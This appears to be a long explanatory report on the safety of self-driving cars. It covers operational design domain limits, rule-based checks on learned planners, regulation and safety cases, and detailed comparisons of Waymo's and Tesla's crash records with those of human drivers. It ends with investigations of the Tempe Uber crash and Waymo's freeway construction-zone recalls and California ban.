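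d = v · t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, this is about 21 metres on a dry road, where a is 7 m/s². On the wet road a falls to 4 m/s² and the distance rises to 31 metres. The rain also scatters the lidar's light, so the car now reliably detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only 30 metres ahead. It can no longer stop in time. At 30 km/h it needs only 13 metres, so the first response is to slow down.

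The rain is still above the limit, so the car has to end the trip. It can't hand over control, because the passenger is in the back seat and may not have a licence. The car is also halfway through an unprotected left turn. If its only rule were to stop at once, it would stop in the path of the oncoming van. It therefore has to finish the turn, leave the main road and park in a side street, driving for perhaps a minute in conditions it wasn't designed for. Every ODD needs a margin for this, and the developer has to test the car beyond the written limit to confirm that the margin exists. Meanwhile, the control centre stops sending out cars and calls back those the rain hasn't reached.

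The hardest part is detecting when the car has left the conditions it is allowed to drive in. Rain that makes driving dangerous also degrades the sensors used to detect it, and a camera with a wet lens may show an empty road when it isn't empty. A separate rain sensor, or a warning from another car two streets away, gives the system evidence that doesn't depend on the degraded sensors.

An hour later the rain drops to 2 mm an hour. Every condition on the developer's list is met again, so the service restarts, even though an underpass is now flooded. The list has a limit for rainfall but none for standing water.

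### Maps and people in a control room

Detailed maps also make the task smaller. A car that has the positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights doesn't have to work them out from the image, and it can tell which light applies to a left turn. Sisask and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a perfect map when the service covers only one city, but not to assume perfect detection of other road users. The car still has to be able to recognise the road layout from its sensors, because a map shows the road as it was when surveyed. If roadworks have since moved a lane, the car needs to detect the difference and rely on its sensors over the map.

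In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a route, for instance by confirming that a lane behind traffic cones is open, and the car does the driving. J3016 distinguishes this from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. Remote assistance suits a car that has stopped because its software has low confidence in what to do next. It can't prevent a collision one second away, and it doesn't help when the software has high confidence in a wrong decision, because the car then doesn't request help.

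Companies also set staffing on the assumption that cars will need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour. That is enough work for about eight people, and the company employs twelve. If a storm makes 300 cars ask for help at once, the last of them waits over twelve minutes, possibly in a traffic lane. Cars therefore need to be able to stop safely without an answer.

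### Written rules over a learned planner

A developer can also write rules that check what a learned planner proposes. An early version for motorway driving, from 2021, used "safety cages", which step in when the network makes an unsafe decision. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* reports that training with the cages also improved the network. In a critical simulated scenario with the cages switched off, a network trained with them kept a minimum gap of 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 seconds for one trained without them. Very small networks crashed in every test when trained without the cages, but in none when trained with them.

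Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, applied rules to DiffusionDrive, the planner that features in many of the NAVSIM experiments. They concentrated on its worst failures, the scenes where it scores zero because it collides, leaves the drivable area or goes the wrong way. During training, they added three penalties to the planner's usual loss:

L_total = L_base + λ_DAC · L_DAC + λ_Col · L_Col + λ_Comf · L_Comf

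L_DAC counts planned positions outside the drivable area, L_Comf penalises jerk above a threshold, and the λs are weights. L_Col penalises coming too close to other road users. With a threshold of 2 metres, a path passing 1.5 metres from a cyclist would incur a penalty of 0.5 at that moment, before averaging, and a path 3 metres away would incur none.

When the system drives, it takes the planner's top-ranked path and creates variations by changing the heading or speed by 5% or shifting the path sideways by less than a metre. It also adds the planner's second- and third-ranked paths. Software then checks all these paths against the map and the predicted movements of other road users, and chooses the safest. In the left-turn example, if the top-ranked path clips a traffic island, a path half a metre to the right may miss it.

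| Result on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a score of zero | 653 | 340 |
| Scenes in which the car leaves the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| No-collision score | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Average score (PDMS) | 88.1 | 90.3 |

Halving the number of complete failures is a large improvement for such simple rules. Nearly all of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, and the collision score hardly changed. A kerb stays where the map shows it, so a rule can check a path against it exactly. To check for a collision, the software has to predict where a cyclist will be in three seconds, and if the prediction is wrong, a dangerous path can pass the check.

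The benchmark also defines the drivable area by a map, so a planner that consults the map has an advantage that it would partly lose where the map is out of date. Sural and Rajkumar assume that the car can locate itself to within a fraction of a lane. They have not yet tried the system on a vehicle, and they don't report how much of the gain came from the training penalties and how much from the checks. The remaining 340 failures are 2.8% of the scenes, far too many for a car without a driver.

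### Is driving a closed task?

Self-play first succeeded in games such as Go, where the board is fixed and the rules define every legal move. If driving in one mapped city were a similarly closed task, enough simulated practice might cover everything that matters. The comparison has some merit, because a service can exclude snow, motorways and unmapped streets. Its cars pass the same junctions thousands of times, so their developer can find the difficult ones and practise them in simulation. Traffic law is also finite, and a car that is unsure can usually slow down or stop, whereas a Go player has to move on its turn.

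But a geofence only limits where the car drives. Inside it, the car can still meet a child chasing a ball, a driver who runs a red light, a police officer whose signals override the traffic lights, or a person in a dinosaur costume. The Tartu researchers had a map of every lane in the service area, and their policy still failed at crossings and junctions, where the difficulty comes from what other people do. The mapped roads can also change, as the flooded underpass shows.

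The more a fleet drives, the more often it encounters rare events that its simulator lacks. Most drivers will never encounter an event that happens once in a million kilometres, but a fleet that drives ten million kilometres a week encounters it ten times a week. If there are hundreds of kinds of such events, some will be missing from any simulator.

Limiting where the car may drive reduces how often it meets something unfamiliar and makes the remaining situations easier to test. The car can still meet things it can't identify, so it needs a reasonable response to them, such as keeping its distance from any unexplained object in the road.

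### Permits, UN rules and safety cases

Regulators use the same limits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, when the public can use the cars. To charge for rides, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. For deployment, the company must describe the ODD, certify that the car can't drive itself outside it, and explain what the car does if it leaves the ODD anyway. In the storm example, that explanation would have to cover the minute between the middle of the junction and the side street. The department began revising its rules in 2025.

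On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles including cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. It gives participating states a common framework on which to base their own approvals, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but does not automatically allow any car onto the road.

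According to electrive, the regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as an attentive and competent human driver. This standard is demanding but hard to measure, because ordinary crash statistics also include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The car must also record safety-relevant events so that investigators can analyse them.

The regulation requires a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring after release, rather than relying mainly on a fixed set of tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the drafting sessions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a parallel UN text, the proposed Global Technical Regulation, contrasts this approach with setting a single performance threshold.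 According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposed text would require evidence from test tracks and real roads as well as virtual tests, so simulation alone would not be enough. The track and road results can also show whether the simulator was realistic, which partly answers Koopman's question about ground truth.

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. UL, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020, and the third edition appeared in 2023. The standard sets out what a safety case has to address, including the ODD, what happens outside it, and the data used for machine learning. It also provides for an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a pass mark or a particular technology. It is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it.

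A safety case has the weakness that the developer writes the argument and chooses most of the evidence, but it does let other people examine the reasoning and challenge it. For the invented robotaxi service, one claim might be that the car stops safely when rain exceeds 10 mm an hour. The argument would be that the car detects such rain within ten seconds and can drive safely for two more minutes, and the evidence would be several hundred runs under sprinklers on a test track. An assessor could accept all of this and still ask what the car does at a flooded underpass after the rain has stopped.

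## Crash records of deployed fleets

Benchmark scores cannot be converted into crash rates on real roads, but several companies now run enough cars to count crashes directly. Waymo has by far the largest record of driving without a human driver. By most measures researchers have tried, its cars crash much less often than people do in the same cities, although the size of the gap depends on what the researchers count. It is much harder to determine whether Waymo's training data contributed to the lower crash rate.

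### Counting crashes and miles

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. In the United States, the crash counts for self-driving cars come from the Standing General Order, a rule that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced in 2021. Companies must report crashes in which automation was active within 30 seconds of impact. At first the order covered any physical contact. Since June 2025, its damage thresholds have been closer to those for police reports. The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that publish their mileage, as Waymo does.

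Researchers calculate human drivers' crash rates from police reports and government estimates of traffic. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that the police never hear about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Waymo therefore assumes that 100 injury crashes occur for every 68 on record, which raises the human injury crash rate by 47%. It does not correct for underreporting of crashes that set off an airbag or cause serious injury.

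Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or the cars involved. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven cars in crashes. Using the number of crashes instead would make robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

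Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the counties it serves, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if something touched its car. In October 2025, a Waymo car stopped in a lane of US 101 in San Francisco. A driver going around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo's comparison leaves this crash out because nothing touched its car and because it happened on a freeway. Police data also leave out vehicles that nothing touched, so the same rule applies to human drivers, but it favours robotaxis if they stop in awkward places more often than people do.

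### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates below are crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Crashes avoided, by Waymo's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
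| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The last row represents about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of between 85% and 99%, so chance can't explain the gap. The count could be too low, however, because Waymo needs a police report to confirm a serious injury and lists a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

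Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while the Waymo was waiting at a light or stop sign. Responsibility seemed mixed or unclear in only four, although Waymo wrote the descriptions.

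Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The later study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports the same figures. Peer reviewers can examine the method and anyone can download the crash list, but only Waymo supplies the mileage.

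### Insurance claims

The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a comparison that used liability claims instead of police reports. People make these claims against the party they hold responsible, so being hit from behind at a red light adds much less to the count. An early study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later one covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall.

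Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, so some of that advantage might come from better brakes and other safety equipment. The later study also compared them with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

### The Insurance Institute's study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, released a preprint on Waymo's safety record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The institute's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives the same figure. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

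The three researchers read the crash descriptions in every company's reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They accepted an answer if at least two of them agreed on it, and discussed the remaining cases. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered yes for 25 crashes, maybe for 39 and no for 308.

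They counted the yes and maybe cases, 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%. The result depends heavily on their judgement. Counting only the 25 clear cases would make Waymo's rate 88% lower than the human one, while counting all 372 reports would make it 83% higher. The last comparison would be absurd because it sets crashes that only scratched a bumper against crashes serious enough for the police, but people make it whenever they divide a robotaxi company's raw reports by its mileage.

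Some of the more striking results come from very few crashes. The paper reports that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, but there were only two such crashes. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that was also based on two crashes.

San Francisco is a more serious puzzle. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% there for all crashes and about 76% for those with injuries, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. The two human benchmarks for injury crashes point to another cause. The middle column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes:

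| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues' benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

Without the correction, the benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco they differ by a factor of more than three. Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo mostly didn't drive, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use, and dense districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo's choice seems closer to the right comparison, but the size of the difference makes the exact 90% figure doubtful. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lowest benchmark in the table, 1.27.

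### How many miles without a death?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated how much. Americans then suffered about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have only a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from dividing 3 by 0.0000000109, the same calculation as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' test of a simulated driver, but with miles in place of clips. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a passage from the report that Smith (2018) sent to a mailing list on system safety in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*.

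Each death during the count raises the distance:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence of matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the figure in the first row, but they included deaths. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, one person died in a collision of at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo car. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car and was thrown into the road. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August, but it falls outside the mileage count, which ended earlier and doesn't cover Dallas. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them.

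With two deaths, Waymo would need about 578 million miles. At its recent pace of roughly 4 million miles a week, it would reach that total in another year and a half, if there were no further deaths. Counting only the deaths that Waymo caused would apparently leave none, but the human rate would then also have to exclude deaths that the driver didn't cause. If that halved the human rate, the death-free distance required would double to 550 million miles.

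RAND's national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison. On surface streets in the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, compared with Waymo's two. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. The record therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, but it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough to report deaths separately.

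Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles than proving equality. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement in the death rate, but criticises this and similar estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. The figure of 275 million miles doesn't rely on a bell curve because it is calculated directly from the chance of having no deaths.

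### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drivers must watch at all times. In early 2026 it reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* gives 5.1 million miles per major collision for the system, 2.3 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on, and 699,000 for the average US driver. On those numbers, the system looks about seven times safer than the average driver.

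Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged the comparison in a letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Drawing largely on a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla counts crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars but compares them with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are milder. Tesla's cars are much newer than the average American car. The company attributes a crash to the system only if the system was on within the last five seconds, compared with 30 seconds under the federal order. It could therefore leave out a crash that the system caused if the driver took control six seconds before impact. Tesla's servers may never receive data from a crash that destroys a car's communications.

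Tesla replies in its method notes that crashes with a towed vehicle are the closest match in the national data, because they don't depend on whether anyone was injured. It accepts that such differences may raise or lower the US average, and puts more weight on the comparison between its own cars with and without the system. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, the safety researcher who questioned Waymo's simulations, dismisses an earlier edition of Tesla's report as marketing rather than serious safety analysis.

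Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes differences in vehicle age and in how the company detects crashes. In its data for European regulators, Tesla reports that major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with the system on, depending on the type of road. But drivers choose when to turn the system on, and Tesla says it can't control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres.

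That choice alone could produce a large difference. Suppose there is one major collision per 4 million easy miles and one per million hard miles, whether the system or a person is driving. If 90% of the system's miles are easy but only half of manual miles are, the system will have 48% fewer collisions per mile without being any safer. These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller, but Tesla's data can't rule out one this large.

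The figures also describe a car and a person together. If a system would crash every 100,000 miles by itself, but its drivers prevented 98 of every 100 crashes, the record would show one crash every 5 million miles. So even a perfect comparison of supervised driving wouldn't show how safe the car would be without the driver.

Reuters also interviewed people who had labelled Tesla's training videos. Seven of them said they wouldn't trust the system to drive them, and one said, "We have all seen it fail" (Carrier Management, 2026). Their accounts are good evidence of the kinds of mistake the system makes, but probably not of how often it makes them, because Tesla selects difficult scenes for labelling.

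### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin is closer to Waymo's, but its record covers few miles. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles, and described this as several times worse than human driving. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) notes that the service launched with human safety monitors in the cars.

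Fortune's comparison makes the same mistake of comparing raw federal reports with more serious human crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that 22% of the crashes in the reports they read might have been reported to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about three such crashes, or one every 265,000 miles. The human average in their study was close to that, at one every 246,000 miles. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because the federal order no longer required reports of many trivial incidents by the time its service began. Tesla's robotaxis may therefore have crashed more often than people do, even with monitors aboard, but there were too few crashes to establish this.

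Outsiders could settle part of the question by reading the crash descriptions, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, but Tesla redacts most of the important details, which it says are confidential business information. Its more recent reports look better. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, a filing for mid-June to mid-July 2026 listed two incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla. One month without mileage figures isn't enough to calculate a crash rate.

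### Objections to Waymo's record

**The human average is a low standard.** It includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows what they change on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs.

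**Many of the cars are empty.** In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. This lowers injury rates regardless of how well the cars drive. It can't explain most of the gap, because airbags also go off in empty Waymo cars, and crashes with airbags are also down by 82%.

**The conditions are easy.** Waymo's record comes from mapped city streets with hardly any snow, inside the limits of its operational design domain. Comparing it with human drivers in the same cities accounts for much of this, but not all. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets, that would help explain why its crashes were less severe. But 41% of its crashes happened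 in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers' crashes, so it may have driven more at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody has the mileage figures to correct for either difference. David Zipper, a transport researcher at MIT, argues that we don't yet know whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver (Fortune, 2026).

**The software keeps changing.** Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and several generations of cars, so years of good driving could mask a bad recent release. Waymo replies that newer miles make up most of the total and that smaller samples would be less conclusive. As a rough check, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at both 170 million and 271 million miles, so the newest 100 million miles must have been about as safe as the older ones relative to the benchmark. A single faulty release could still go unnoticed.

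Waymo's raw crash reports fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. This is weaker evidence, because some of the fall must come from the 2025 change to the federal order, which removed many minor incidents from the count.

Waymo wrote the crash reports, measured the miles and carried out most of the analyses. NHTSA can investigate missing reports, and it would be hard to hide a serious injury from the police and the other driver. The Insurance Institute's study is the best independent check so far, but it relies on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo employees to write guidelines for such comparisons. An audit of the mileage, or a federal requirement to report it, would do more to address this reliance on Waymo than another analysis of the same data.

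**City-wide injuries haven't fallen noticeably.** In Teoh and colleagues' data, police recorded 11,511 human-driver involvements in injury or fatal crashes in the San Francisco area in 2022 and 11,470 in 2024, after Waymo expanded there. But Waymo's 13.5 million miles in 2024 were only about 0.13% of the traffic on those roads. Even at Waymo's high estimate of the human crash rate, its cars would have avoided about 80 injury crashes that year, or 0.7% of the total. Normal yearly variation can hide an effect that small.

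A larger fleet could also add traffic. At 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, Waymo's cars would increase the total number of injury crashes only if more than 82% of their miles were ones that nobody would otherwise have driven. Waymo argues that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes, but the relevant figure is the share of its own miles that are additional. Trips that replace a bus ride or a walk add miles, as do empty trips between passengers, so the benefit to a city is smaller than the rate per mile suggests, though probably still positive.

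### Can crash rates show which training data are safer?

It is tempting to treat Waymo and Tesla as a test of two ways to train a car. Too much else differs between them:

| | Waymo robotaxis | Tesla supervised cars | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aboard who can step in | No | Yes, the driver | Yes, monitors at launch |
| Main sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Where they drive | Mapped city streets, for the miles in the comparison | Wherever owners use the system, including highways | Part of Austin |
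| Miles behind the crash figures | 271.3 million | 4.4 billion | About 0.8 million |
| Crashes in the headline figure | Injuries, airbags, serious injuries | Airbags | All reports under the federal order |

Waymo's cars can also request remote assistance, and a separate layer of software checks their planned paths. If Waymo's cars detect a pedestrian at night that a Tesla misses, the reason might be lidar, a slower speed or better training examples, and the crash rate doesn't show which. William Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that there aren't enough data to show that one type of technology is safer than the rest.

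Both companies rely mainly on recorded driving, so they don't represent opposite sides of the argument about road and internet data. Waymo, which has the stronger crash record, also uses a language model trained on general web data. Its record is weak evidence that internet data make cars safer, just as Tay is weak evidence of the opposite. Much of that record may predate the web-trained parts of Waymo's current system.

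A proper test would randomly assign identical cars on the same streets to two models that differ only in their training data. If one dataset reduced injury crashes by 20% from Waymo's current rate of 0.67 per million miles, each half of the fleet would have to drive about 530 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. The combined distance is nearly four times Waymo's whole record, or about five years of driving at its recent pace.

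Counting every reported contact would shorten the test. There are about six contacts per million miles, so each half would need only around 60 million miles, and Waymo could finish in seven or eight months. But many of these contacts involve another driver bumping into a stationary car, which better training can do little to prevent. A company would also have to keep both models unchanged throughout the test, even if it found an improvement in the first week.

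## Reports of individual failures

Recall filings, regulators' orders and accident investigations examine individual failures, including dangerous driving that ends without a crash. A randomised trial could show that one training dataset leads to fewer crashes than another, but explaining a single mistake requires examining the event itself.

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and fix it. This counts as a recall even if the fix is a remote software update. These reports, which the companies write themselves, are good evidence that a failure happened, and some describe how. But they rarely include the distance the fleet drove without the failure, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate from them. They also contain little information about training data. Commentators who blame a failure on a gap in the data are usually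 inferring it from what the car did.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, examined the car's logs and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

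The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. At about 70 km/h, the car needed less than 40 metres to stop. But the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but it delayed its response by a second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing hard braking.

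The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's weak assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its test drivers, and Arizona's lack of oversight.

This is a documented gap in the software's design rather than in its training data. More recordings of people crossing mid-block would probably have helped little as long as the software discarded the positions that showed Herzberg moving. Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and resumed them that December with two employees in each car. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay.

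### Waymo's first freeway pause

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in November 2025. It prepared partly in simulation, and *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how the company produced varied training examples by changing its own car's behaviour, other drivers' actions and the surrounding conditions. Waymo also worked with the California Highway Patrol on procedures for driverless cars.

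The first reported problems occurred in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times on 11 and 19 April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) it filed with NHTSA.

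CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride in May. He said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights while police chased it, and that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die. Passengers cannot reliably judge speed in such conditions, but Waymo's filing also describes cars entering construction zones "at speed".

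The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software that was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June. Public rides resumed on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

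### California's order

Despite the new software, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter (2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down.

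On 6 November, Waymo also adjusted where its cars were allowed to drive, to reduce the risk of their entering closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered closed lanes anyway, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that Waymo's cars had continued to enter construction zones despite the changes made after May (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The order, which became public on 17 November, applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had been offering them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas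 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals from police. Rivers reported on 30 November that each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for closed lanes and kept the cars off freeways in the interim. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not make the system better at driving near roadworks. California's restriction will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

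Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents, so they do not affect its crash comparison with human drivers, which excludes freeways in any case.

The complete ban from freeways is also a more dependable limit than the adjustment of 6 November, because Waymo can enforce it with only a map that shows which roads are freeways. Keeping cars out of construction zones while they still use freeways requires Waymo to know about every closure, including one that a crew moved an hour ago, or the car to recognise the closure by itself.

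### Did the freeway software lack training data?

According to Waymo's filing on the spring incidents, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The form's field for the cause of the defect is empty.

The two faults need different remedies. Suppose a Waymo car is driving beside an empty closed lane when a lorry ahead brakes hard. A planner that gives great weight to avoiding the lorry and little to staying out of the closure will steer between the cones, even if the car has recognised every one of them. More pictures of cones would not fix that, though they might help if the car had taken the cones for a row of separate obstacles with gaps wide enough to drive through.

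Benchmarks might not reveal either fault. NAVSIM takes its drivable area from a map. If the map doesn't show a temporary closure, a path that passes between two cones without hitting anything gets full marks for staying on the road.

Philip Koopman favours an explanation based on how the system learns. According to Clubic, he told The Verge that Waymo has struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end AI. Something familiar in an unusual setting can confuse such a system. This is plausible for cones, because a few cones on a city street often surround a hole that a car can drive around, and a model trained mainly on cities might treat a row of cones on a freeway the same way.

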